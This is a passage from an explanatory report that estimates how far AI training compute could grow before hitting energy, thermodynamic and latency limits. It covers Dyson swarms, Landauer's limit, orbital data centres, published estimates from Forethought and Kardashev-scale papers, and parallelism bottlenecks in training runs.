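where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10^-8 watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvin, R is 2.6×10^11 meters, or 1.7 AU, slightly beyond the orbit of Mars. (Light takes nearly half an hour to cross a sphere that wide, which limits how closely its computers could work together.) At 1 AU, the swarm would run at 394 kelvin (121°C), too hot for most of today's chips.

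Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase ten times as many bits at 30 kelvin as at 300. But a surface at a tenth of the temperature radiates only a ten-thousandth of the power per square metre, so the swarm would need ten thousand times the area.

| Temperature (kelvin) | Radius (AU) | Mass at 1 kilogram per square meter | Orders above 10^27 at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
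| 1,000 | 0.15 | 2% of Mercury | 26.1 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 2.5 Mercurys | 26.6 |
| 100 | 15 | 11 Earths | 27.1 |
| 30 | 170 | 4.4 Jupiters | 27.6 |
| 10 | 1,500 | a third of the Sun | 28.1 |

The swarm at 30 kelvin would need about three times the combined mass of all the planets, and most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials.

Wright derives a more exact rate of computation:

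erasures per second = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_s)

Here L is the Sun's output and T_s its surface temperature, about 5,800 kelvin. The last factor is the share of the sunlight that an ideal engine could turn into work, 95% at 300 kelvin. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat leaving by conduction at the same temperature. At 300 kelvin the formula gives 1.7×10^47 erasures a second, only 0.1 orders of magnitude more than the Sun's output divided by kT ln 2.

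Doubling the material of a complete swarm would let it run cooler, but it would add only 19% to the computing rate. Wright concludes that the best use of limited material is generally a small, hot swarm close to the star. Computers like today's would gain even less from a large, cold swarm, because they use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit requires and only need to be cool enough to work.

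The temperature of space sets a lower bound on how cold the computers can run. Microwave radiation left over from the early universe fills space at 2.7 kelvin, and a radiator can lose heat only while it is warmer than that, as Gurses (2026) notes in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. Computing at 2.7 kelvin would be 110 times as efficient as at 300 kelvin, which would raise the Sun's total to 28.7 orders of magnitude above the reference run. A swarm that cold would need a radius of at least a third of a light-year. Even at one gram per square meter, it would have more than 60 times the mass of Jupiter.

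### Matrioshka brains

In 1999 Robert Bradbury proposed using a swarm's waste heat to run more computers. A second swarm would surround the first, absorb its heat, compute with it and give off cooler heat to a third. He called this a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls. According to Gurses, Bradbury estimated 10^42 operations a second from 10^26 watts, which works out to 10^-16 joules per operation, about 35,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 kelvin. Anders Sandberg, who wrote about such computers around the same time, calculated how many bits they could erase at Landauer's limit.

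At that limit, the extra layers turn out to be useless. Suppose an inner swarm runs at temperature T₁ and an outer one at T₂. By Wright's formula, their computing rates are proportional to:

inner: 1/T₁ − 1/T_s

outer: 1/T₂ − 1/T₁

total: 1/T₂ − 1/T_s

The inner temperature cancels, so the total equals what the outer swarm could do alone. If the engines that turn light into work are less than ideal, the inner swarm reduces the total.

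Nesting does help computers that operate far above Landauer's limit, because the number of operations then depends on how much work the swarm can extract. Work that runs a computer turns back into heat, and a cooler layer can extract more work from that heat. Wright calculates that five layers, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin, could do work at 3.6 times the Sun's power output. An unlimited number of layers over the same range would raise this only to about 5.4 times. These are gains of 0.6 and 0.8 orders of magnitude over a single swarm at 300 kelvin.

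Most of the extra area goes into the coldest layers. Adding just one layer at 1,000 kelvin inside a swarm at 300 kelvin would increase the work by about 60% with 1% more area. However, the computers in that layer would have to run at 727°C, far hotter than silicon chips can tolerate.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The sky is slowly cooling as the universe expands. In 2017 Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued that a civilization could exploit this by storing its energy and waiting. After more than a trillion years, the background temperature will be roughly 10^-30 kelvin, and the same energy could then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures. They called this aestivation, the term for animals sleeping through a hot season, and suggested that it might explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations.

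Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that waiting gains nothing. The aestivation argument assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by heating the cosmic background. But the universe contains many systems that are far from maximum entropy, such as matter that could serve as blank memory. Moving an unwanted bit into one of these systems uses up one bit of its remaining order, and that ratio is the same now as in the distant future.

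Their reply answers the case for waiting, but it doesn't offer a practical way around the heat problem. A swarm running at Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin would erase about 10^47 bits a second. If those bits were stored instead of being erased, and each atom of Mercury could hold one, they would fill the planet in about a minute. Waiting also wastes a star's energy, because the star keeps shining whether or not anyone collects its light. Wright points out that a swarm can't store a significant part of that energy without eventually tearing itself apart.

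### How long construction could take

Lifting all of Mercury's material out of its own gravity would take about 1.8×10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in less than 80 minutes, but the sunlight that falls on Mercury would take more than 300,000 years to supply it. Builders could work much faster if they put the first collectors into orbit early and used the power from these to mine material for more, because the number of collectors would then grow exponentially.

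Armstrong and Sandberg analyzed a plan of this kind in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They assumed that turning mined material into working collectors takes five years, and calculated that robots could take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four. The title refers to the six hours of the Sun's output that would be needed to launch probes to other galaxies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such work exploratory engineering, which aims to show that there is a plausible way to build a technology, without predicting when anyone will build it.

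The plan depends on self-replicating industry, meaning machines that can mine, refine and manufacture everything needed to make more of themselves. The world now uses 1.9×10^13 watts, which would have to double 44 times to reach the Sun's output.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 32 years | Growth of world energy use since 1964 | 1,400 years |
| 6 years | Latest doubling in the world's robots | 260 years |
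| 1 year | Forethought's estimate for early automated industry | 44 years |
| 6 weeks | Rats in good conditions | 5 years |

The first row uses the average growth rate that Nachtrieb and Smith report, 2.1% a year. The other rows use figures from Forethought's 2025 work on an "industrial explosion". In that scenario, AI first makes human workers more productive by directing them, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and the number of robots starts to double without human labor.

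Forethought reached its one-year estimate in two ways. American factories take about two years to produce goods worth as much as their own buildings and equipment, and skilled AI management might shorten that to a year or less. A humanoid robot that worked as well as a productive person would earn back its cost in about five months at today's prices, though shortages of other equipment would slow this down. Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Based on past cost trends, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Forethought considers days or weeks the shortest plausible doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days.

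There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Epoch AI accepts that the fruit fly shows physical things can double quickly, but considers it weak evidence about industry because a different comparison would give a different answer. The projected speedup also assumes that cost trends continue through a billionfold increase in robots. Forethought's most aggressive version of that calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that the method becomes unreliable long before the end of the extrapolation.

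The value of a factory's output also doesn't show how long its machines take to reproduce. A self-replicating industry would have to reproduce every essential machine, and the slowest to build could hold back the rest. A chip plant, for example, now takes years to build. An industry that depended on fuel-efficient shipments from the Earth to Mercury also could not double every week, because each trip takes more than three months.

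Energy would probably not be the obstacle. A solar panel on the ground typically takes about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. In constant sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would take about a week. Epoch AI also cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build, which he finds could double in a matter of weeks. Nobody has shown that a complete industry, including chip plants, could double that fast. But even if each doubling took ten years instead of the estimated one, 44 doublings would take less than 500 years.

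### Orbital data centers in 2026

Launches from Earth have supplied very little of this. By 2023, all the solar panels in Earth orbit covered about 0.1 square kilometers, according to Wright.

On October 1, 2026, Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research program on computing in space. The satellite carries four of the company's TPU chips, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Together, the chips probably draw no more than a few kilowatts. Later that month, the satellite returned its first response from an AI model. *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes it as the first from a data-center-class TPU in orbit.

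The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one 700-watt H100 chip in late 2025. It raised $250 million in August 2026, but may have trouble booking rockets after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 in 2028, according to *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026).

SpaceX has much larger plans. In June 2026 it presented a satellite design called AI1 with 120 kilowatts of computing hardware and a peak of 150 kilowatts, according to a Tom's Hardware article cited in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026). Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reports that the first satellite is due to launch in late 2027. It will carry a version of Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin computer, so each satellite is roughly equivalent to one data center rack.

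On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed up to a million of these satellites, under the name Starmind. The license requires SpaceX to launch only one by November 2033. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year and acknowledges that this would take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. At 100 tons per launch and Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, those launches would add about 1.5 gigawatts a year.

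Cost is also in dispute. Musk predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. (Canales previously worked at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license.) Other companies are still pursuing the idea. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data center satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

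| Power supply or use | Watts | Orders below the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher prototype's chips | a few thousand | 23 |
| One AI1 satellite | 1.2×10^5 | 21.5 |
| One million AI1 satellites | 1.2×10^11 | 15.5 |
| World energy use | 1.9×10^13 | 13.3 |
| Sunlight that meets the Earth | 1.7×10^17 | 9.3 |

A million AI1 satellites could perform about 1.5×10^30 FLOP in a year at the reference run's efficiency, 3.2 orders of magnitude above the reference run. Musk sees a path to launching a terawatt of computing each year. At that rate, matching the Sun's output would take 380 trillion years, so only industry that grows in space could build a Dyson swarm.

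### Beyond one star

Kardashev put the output of a galaxy at 4×10^37 watts, about 10^11 times that of the Sun. One year of that power would support 5×10^56 FLOP at today's efficiency, which is 29.7 orders of magnitude above the reference run. With computation at Landauer's limit for 300 kelvin, the gap would be 37.6 orders of magnitude.

Growth would slow down long before a civilization captured that much. Nachtrieb and Smith assume that it expands as a sphere of radius X and uses all the starlight inside. Its power is then proportional to X³, so to keep its energy use growing at a rate r, the edge must move outward at:

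speed = r × X / 3

The edge of the sphere can't move faster than light. If energy use grows 1% a year, the edge reaches that speed at a radius of 300 light-years. At 15% a year, it does so at 20 light-years. After that, energy use can grow no faster than the cube of time. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light-years from the Sun, so gaining the last of the eleven orders of magnitude would take at least 75,000 years.

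## What is the total distance, and why do published counts disagree?

The largest training runs are between about 5 and 27 orders of magnitude below the limits on computation, depending on how much energy people capture and how efficiently their computers use it. The table combines three energy supplies with three levels of efficiency. Each cell gives the compute that one year of the supply would power, in orders of magnitude above the reference run of 10^27 FLOP, followed by a likely range.

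| Energy supply | Today's efficiency (4×10^11 FLOP per joule) | CMOS ceiling, 16-bit (2.9×10^14) | Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per FLOP (3×10^19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity, 2025 | 4.6 (4.3–4.9) | 7.5 (6.6–8.4) | 12.5 (11.3–13.0) |
| All sunlight meeting the Earth | 9.3 (9.0–9.6) | 12.2 (11.3–13.1) | 17.2 (16.0–17.7) |
| Whole output of the Sun | 18.7 (18.4–19.0) | 21.5 (20.6–22.4) | 26.6 (25.4–27.1) |

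Replacing world electricity with the Sun's entire power output adds 14.1 orders of magnitude, and raising efficiency from today's level to Landauer's limit adds 7.9. More than half of the largest distance therefore comes from energy that nobody yet captures.

Each column's range comes from different errors. At today's efficiency, the number of operations in the reference run cancels out, so the distance is the year's energy divided by the run's energy. For world electricity, that is 1.03×10^20 / 2.5×10^15, or about 41,000. The main uncertainty is how much energy the run used. If it lasted 50 days instead of 100, the distance would grow by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

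The other two columns use a fixed efficiency, so they depend on how many operations the run performed, which is uncertain by about half an order of magnitude. The CMOS ceiling is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders. Landauer's limit could be 1.1 orders lower if each operation erases 120 bits, as in an ordinary 16-bit multiplier. The ranges are calculated as if these errors were independent.

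These figures leave out practical losses. Solar panels that convert 22% of the light would lower the two sunlight rows by 0.7 orders of magnitude. If future data centers lost as much to idle chips and cooling as today's do, the two right-hand columns would also fall by 0.7. Keeping waste heat to 1,200 terawatts, to avoid overheating the planet, would reduce the middle row to 7.2, 10.0 and 15.1. Reversible computing could raise the last column by an unknown amount.

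### Forethought's count

Forethought made a similar count in 2025, in a note it describes as rough. It wanted to know how far AI could improve if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. These systems could write better software, design better chips, or run chip factories, and each improvement would speed up the next.

To add these gains, Forethought measures them in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, a run of 10^27 FLOP with that method counts as 10^28 FLOP of effective compute.

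| Source of growth | Orders added | Running total | Running total without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 | – |
| Better chip technology | 6 | 19 | 6 |
| More chips, powered from the Earth | 5 | 24 | 11 |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 9 | 33 | 20 |

Improving chip technology adds about two orders of magnitude with the present type of chip, and about six if efficiency approaches Landauer's limit. The five orders for chip production on Earth combine a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, with a 3,000-fold increase in the energy people capture. Collecting sunlight in space then multiplies the energy by another billion.

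Forethought's hardware total is 20 orders of magnitude, 6.6 fewer than the 26.6 in the first table, although both counts end with the same star and the same thermodynamic limit. Changing Forethought's assumptions one at a time accounts for the difference.

| Change | Orders |
|---|---|
| Forethought's hardware total with the whole Sun | 20.0 |
| Keep the fractions that it rounded off | +1.0 |
| Start from 4×10^11 FLOP per joule instead of 10^13 | +1.4 |
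| Start from one training run instead of all AI chips | +1.3 |
| Compare a full year with a 100-day run | +0.6 |
| Give AI all the energy instead of 10–30% | +0.8 |
| Use the Sun's full output | +1.6 |
| Total | 26.6 |

(The steps add up to 26.7 because each is rounded separately.)

The rounding matters because Forethought always rounded down. Its chip technology figure is 6.5 orders of magnitude before rounding, and a 300,000-fold increase in chip production is 5.5 orders.

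The 1.4 orders for starting efficiency are a real omission, because Forethought starts from a chip's peak efficiency, far above what training runs achieve.

Forethought asks about AI progress as a whole, so starting from all AI chips is reasonable. At the middle of Forethought's range, those chips drew about 5.7 gigawatts, roughly 20 times as much as the reference run. Someone asking how large a training run could become should start from one run instead, but then has to assume that a single run could use every chip.

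The last step, 1.6 orders, has two causes of about equal size. Forethought applies the growth in total energy to AI's share of electricity, but electricity is only about a sixth of the energy people use. The calculation excludes the other five sixths from what AI could use, even after people have built collectors around the Sun. Forethought also uses a round factor of a billion for the step into space, while the Sun emits nearly seven billion times as much power as Forethought's estimate for solar energy on Earth.

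None of these changes requires different physics. They also raise Forethought's figure for the Earth from 11 orders to 17.2, although the last step adds 1.2 orders there instead of 1.6.

Forethought's starting point is also out of date. AI-focused data centers used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and by July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts. At 30 gigawatts, AI would be using 0.9% of the world's electricity. Forethought allowed for AI's share to rise a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, and about 0.7 orders of magnitude of that rise would already have happened.

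### How much room software has left

The 13 orders of magnitude for software are the largest and least certain item in Forethought's count. Forethought estimates them by comparing AI training with human learning, and then estimating how much better than a human a learner could be.

A human brain does perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so growing up and learning a profession takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought expected GPT-6 to need 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, AI training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought then added 4 to 12 orders for improvements on the brain. This gave a total of 9 to 17, and Forethought took the midpoint.

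Forethought's estimate of GPT-6's training compute turned out to be about a hundred times too high. Forethought had assumed that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT before GPT-5 was roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the previous one, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 10^27 FLOP, about what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend. Using this estimate for GPT-6 reduces the gap between AI and human learning from five orders of magnitude to three.

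The figure for the brain is no more certain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* reports estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second, depending on which events in the brain count as operations. At the top of that range, human learning takes 10^26 FLOP, and the reference run is only one order of magnitude less efficient.

The two kinds of operation are also probably not equally useful. A person's 10^24 FLOP produces an expert in one or two fields, while a language model learns something about nearly all of them. The count also leaves out whatever computation evolution took to shape the brain a person starts with.

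Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), list seven ways a machine could learn more efficiently than the human brain and give a range for each improvement.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3–10× |
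| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Faster communication between copies | 3–10× |

Multiplying the low ends together gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the three orders between the reference run and a human lifetime gives 7 to 13 orders for software.

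The first row of the table has the widest range. That row relies on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, that ratio would give the brain 2×10^15 pieces of data. At one piece per second, it sees only 10^9 in 30 years. By the Chinchilla formula, a smaller model with more data could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

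That calculation has several weak points. A second of sight and sound could easily count as a thousand pieces of data, which would make the shortage a thousand times smaller. The formula comes from networks that predict text, and nothing shows that brains follow it. The formula also gives the compute saved at a fixed level of ability, whereas Davidson and Houlden interpret their total as the ability gained from fixed compute. They expect the possible savings at a fixed level to be much smaller. Nobody could, for example, train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

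There is little historical evidence for such large gains. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and they know of no much larger example. But this finding also measures savings at a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't show how far ability could rise.

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* was far more detailed than its evidence justified. The critic asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The critic also worried that readers would take the formal presentation as a sign of strong evidence.

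Davidson conceded much of this. He had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He called the figure for the learning algorithm "especially ungrounded", agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's range, and added further warnings to the text. He still thought the exercise was somewhat informative, because the interviews identified several important improvements on the brain when they could have identified none.

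The list is decent evidence that human learning is not the best possible, because some items, such as studying relevant material for more hours a day, clearly apply to machines. It gives almost no evidence about the upper limit. The hardware total is fairly well founded, since astronomers know the Sun's output to within a fraction of a percent, but adding 13 orders of magnitude for software makes the result mostly guesswork. The sum is also valid only if an algorithm that saves compute today would save the same proportion in runs trillions of times larger.

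### Counts based on the Kardashev scale

Two papers from 2026 estimate how much computing a civilization could do at each level of the Kardashev scale. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, by Sachin Sharma, multiplies three quantities:

operations per second = share of power used for computing × total power × FLOP per joule

The paper uses 10^12 FLOP per joule for its main results, which is 2.5 times the reference run's efficiency, and 10^13 to 10^15 for its 2035 scenarios. Sharma chose 10^12 to allow for cooling, data movement and idle time, but it still looks high. At that efficiency, a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP would use 83 gigawatt-hours, while Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies about 190 gigawatt-hours for a run of that size.

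| Civilization | Power (watts) | FLOP/s if all power goes to computing | Orders above 10^27 in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | 2×10^13 | 2×10^25 | 5.8 |
| Type I (a planet) | 10^16 | 10^28 | 8.5 |
| Type II (a star) | 3.8×10^26 | 3.8×10^38 | 19.1 |
| Type III (a galaxy) | 4×10^37 | 4×10^49 | 30.1 |

The figure for a star is 0.4 orders higher than the first table's 18.7, entirely because of the difference in efficiency. The planetary figure is lower than the first table's 9.3 because a Type I civilization has only 10^16 watts, about a seventeenth of the sunlight that hits the Earth.

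That figure is a convention. Gurses explains that Kardashev set Type I at 4×10^12 watts, his estimate of human energy use in 1964. Carl Sagan later set it at 10^16 watts and spaced the types ten orders of magnitude apart. The idea that Type I means all the sunlight reaching a planet came after that. Humanity is therefore 0.7 orders above Kardashev's Type I but 2.7 orders below Sagan's.

Sharma also converts the results into human brains, at 10^16 operations a second each. Humanity's present energy use could then power the equivalent of two billion brains, and a Type I civilization that spent 1% of its power on computing could run one for each of ten billion people. Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine thought, and that the harder question is who gets access to it. The conversion to brains adds at least an order of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction, so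 the FLOP figures are better for comparison.

Gurses counts "control operations", which are smaller than FLOPs. Each one sets a two-valued property of matter, such as the state of a transistor, to a chosen value. The number a civilization can perform per second is its power divided by the energy of each operation. If humanity spent all its energy on switching logic gates, at 0.65 femtojoules of electricity per switch, it could perform 1.3×10^28 control operations a second after allowing for losses in power plants. A civilization with 10^26 watts, working at Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin, could perform 3.5×10^46 a second, which is 18.4 orders of magnitude more.

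This is shorter than 26.6 partly because Gurses starts from all of humanity's energy, which could already power 5.4 orders more computing than the reference run. Gurses also counts single gate switches instead of FLOPs. A modern gate is only 5.4 orders above Landauer's limit, compared with 7.9 for a FLOP in the reference run. The reference run used as much energy per FLOP as about 3,800 gate switches, mainly because moving data, cooling and idle chips all take energy. The first table assumes that a perfect machine would need only ten erasures per FLOP. Counting single switches leaves out this overhead, which accounts for 2.5 orders of possible improvement.

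| Count | Starts from | Ends at | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | All of humanity's energy, at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Whole Sun, same efficiency | 13.3 |
| Gurses | All of humanity's energy, with today's logic gates | 10^26 watts, Landauer's limit | 18.4 |
| Forethought, hardware only | All AI chips in early 2025 | Part of the Sun's output, Landauer's limit | 20 |
| First table in this section | One training run of 10^27 FLOP | Whole Sun, Landauer's limit | 26.6 |
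| Forethought, with software | All AI chips in early 2025 | The same, plus better algorithms | 33 |

More exotic physics would give even larger numbers. Gurses also describes an "ultimate technology" that uses the largest power thought possible for a single system, about 10^52 watts, and dumps its entropy into a black hole of nearly the maximum size. It would perform 2.5×10^104 operations a second, 76 orders of magnitude more than humanity could with today's gates. Gurses presents it as a bound that no system can reach.

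### How many years the distance represents

Dividing the distance by a growth rate converts it to years. Epoch AI publishes three possible rates: 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for the compute used in the largest training runs, 0.4 for the computing power of new AI chips, and 0.17 for chip performance per dollar.

| Limit | Orders | Years at 0.7 | Years at 0.4 | Years at 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
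| World electricity, today's efficiency | 4.6 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| World electricity, CMOS ceiling | 7.5 | 11 | 19 | 44 |
| Sunlight meeting the Earth, today's efficiency | 9.3 | 13 | 23 | 55 |
| Whole Sun, today's efficiency | 18.7 | 27 | 47 | 110 |
| Whole Sun, Landauer's limit | 26.6 | 38 | 66 | 156 |

The table makes the Sun look surprisingly close, but none of these rates could apply to the whole distance.

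The rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year is the least likely to last. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which is a little over 0.2 orders a year. At that pace, runs would lengthen from 100 days to a year in about two and a half years. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

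They can do so for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% for all purposes at the end of 2025. If a single run could eventually take that share, the 0.7 rate could continue for a little over four years and cover about three orders of magnitude.

The rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which tracks the chips sold each quarter since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports faster growth of 3.3-fold a year, or 0.5 orders, but it tracks the total capacity of all chips in use and starts in 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge in sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to the same rate.

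This rate applies to the whole industry's computing power, and only while spending can keep rising. A stock of chips costing a tenth of world output each year would be about 1.5 orders of magnitude larger than the stock at the end of 2026. At 0.4 orders a year, the industry would reach that size in about four years.

The rate of 0.17 orders of magnitude per year could apply to chip technology. It means a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, although the record is short and uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. If efficiency improved at this rate, it would reach the CMOS ceiling in about 17 years and Landauer's limit in 46.

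But energy limits depend on operations per joule, and a chip can become cheaper without using less energy. Gurses cites studies showing that computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, but only about every 2.6 years since 2000. At the slower pace, 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, hardware would reach the CMOS ceiling in 24 years and Landauer's limit in 66. The 66-year figure also assumes that engineers find a replacement for CMOS and improve that replacement at the same pace.

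Growth in the world's energy supply has to provide 14.1 of the 26.6 orders, and none of the three rates measures that growth. By Gurses's figures, humanity's power use has grown by about 0.01 orders a year since 1950. At that rate, 14.1 orders would take about 1,400 years. If self-replicating factories in space doubled the supply every year, it would take 47 years.

Past progress in computing relied much less on using more energy. Gurses finds that the energy per operation fell by 12.7 orders of magnitude from ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, to the supercomputer El Capitan in 2025. Humanity's total power use rose by only 0.8 orders between 1950 and 2025. Efficiency therefore supplied 94% of the growth in computing capacity, and it can supply only 7.9 more orders before reaching Landauer's limit.

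## Could a single training run use that much compute?

The distances so far count every operation that an energy supply could power in a year. A single training run can't use all of them, however many chips a developer has, because much of the work has to happen in order. With methods like today's, training probably starts to lose efficiency between one and four orders of magnitude above the reference run. Signal delays prevent runs from growing beyond about nine orders of magnitude above it, even on favorable assumptions.

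### Splitting a run across chips

Training adjusts the model's weights in steps, with one batch of text per step. Each step needs the weights from the previous step, so it can't start until that step ends. Within a step, the computation also has to go through the model's layers in order, first forward and then backward.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways for chips to share the work within a step.

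| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | When chips must communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch, with its own copy of the model | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | When text passes from one group of layers to the next |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer's weights | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
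| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts" in a sparse model, which uses only part of its weights for each token | In nearly every layer |

All four have costs. With data parallelism, each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter in every step. Pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle while they wait for text to reach their layers. If eight groups of layers process a batch cut into eight pieces, each group is idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18%, but each piece is then smaller and uses the chips less efficiently. (Newer schedules can remove the idle time by filling it with other work.)

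Developers combine the methods because the numbers of chips each one uses multiply together, while their communication overheads roughly add. For example, Falcon-180B's developers trained it as 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 groups of layers, with 8 chips sharing each group, for a total of 4,096 chips.

Larger runs give each chip less work per step. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as many chips to do 100 times as much computation in the same time. The usual rule is to make both the model and the training text ten times larger. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumption, the batch can grow only about twofold, so the total work in each step grows about 22-fold. Each chip therefore does about a fifth as much work per step as before.

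A chip runs inefficiently when its share of the work is too small. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic of multiplying them to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so below some size, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic and the chip is often idle. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, that size is about 900 numbers on a side.

### Where training slows down and where it stops

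Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s, looking for the best way to divide each run across the chips. They defined a noticeable fall in efficiency as utilisation dropping below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. In their simulations, ordinary (dense) models reach that point at about 2×10^28 FLOP, 1.3 orders of magnitude above the reference run, and sparse models reach it at 7×10^28 FLOP. Planned data centers could support runs of nearly 2×10^28 FLOP by 2028, so developers may soon test the prediction for dense models.

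Beyond that point, a developer can still train larger models by wasting more of each chip's time. The second limit, at about 2×10^31 FLOP, is absolute. It comes from latency, the minimum delay before a chip can finish even a tiny calculation and pass on the result. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it in a few lines. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens, so with B tokens in each batch:

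number of steps = 20N / B

Each layer takes two matrix multiplications forward and two backward, one after another, so:

shortest possible step = 4 × layers × latency

The steps have to fit into the training time, which gives:

N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × layers × latency)

A three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds could train a model with at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training would take two billion steps of about 4 milliseconds each. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that comes to 2×10^31 FLOP, 4.3 orders of magnitude above the reference run.

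The limit on compute is proportional to the square of the training time, so a one-year run could reach about 3×10^32 FLOP, or 5.5 orders of magnitude above today's runs. The limit is also inversely proportional to the square of the latency, so if the true latency were three times higher than assumed, the limit would be nine times lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate good only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

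### What could raise these limits

The table shows how far efficient three-month training of dense models could extend under different assumptions.

| Change | Efficient up to (FLOP) | Orders above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| None (H100s with 2024 networks) | 2×10^28 | 1.3 |
| Ten times lower latency | 10^29 | 2.0 |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4×10^29 | 2.6 |
| Both hardware changes | 5×10^31 | 4.7 |
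| Batch size grows with the 0.47 power of training tokens | 3×10^30 | 3.5 |
| Batch size grows with the 0.33 power of compute | 3×10^33 | 6.5 |

Newer chips don't automatically raise the limit. In simulation, it was slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and network. Blackwell is better balanced. Its memory is 2.4 times as fast as the H100's, about the same as the gain in arithmetic, and its fast links join the 72 chips in a rack, compared with eight in a standard H100 server. That is a step towards the third row, but a run of 100,000 chips still spans more than a thousand racks. Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017.

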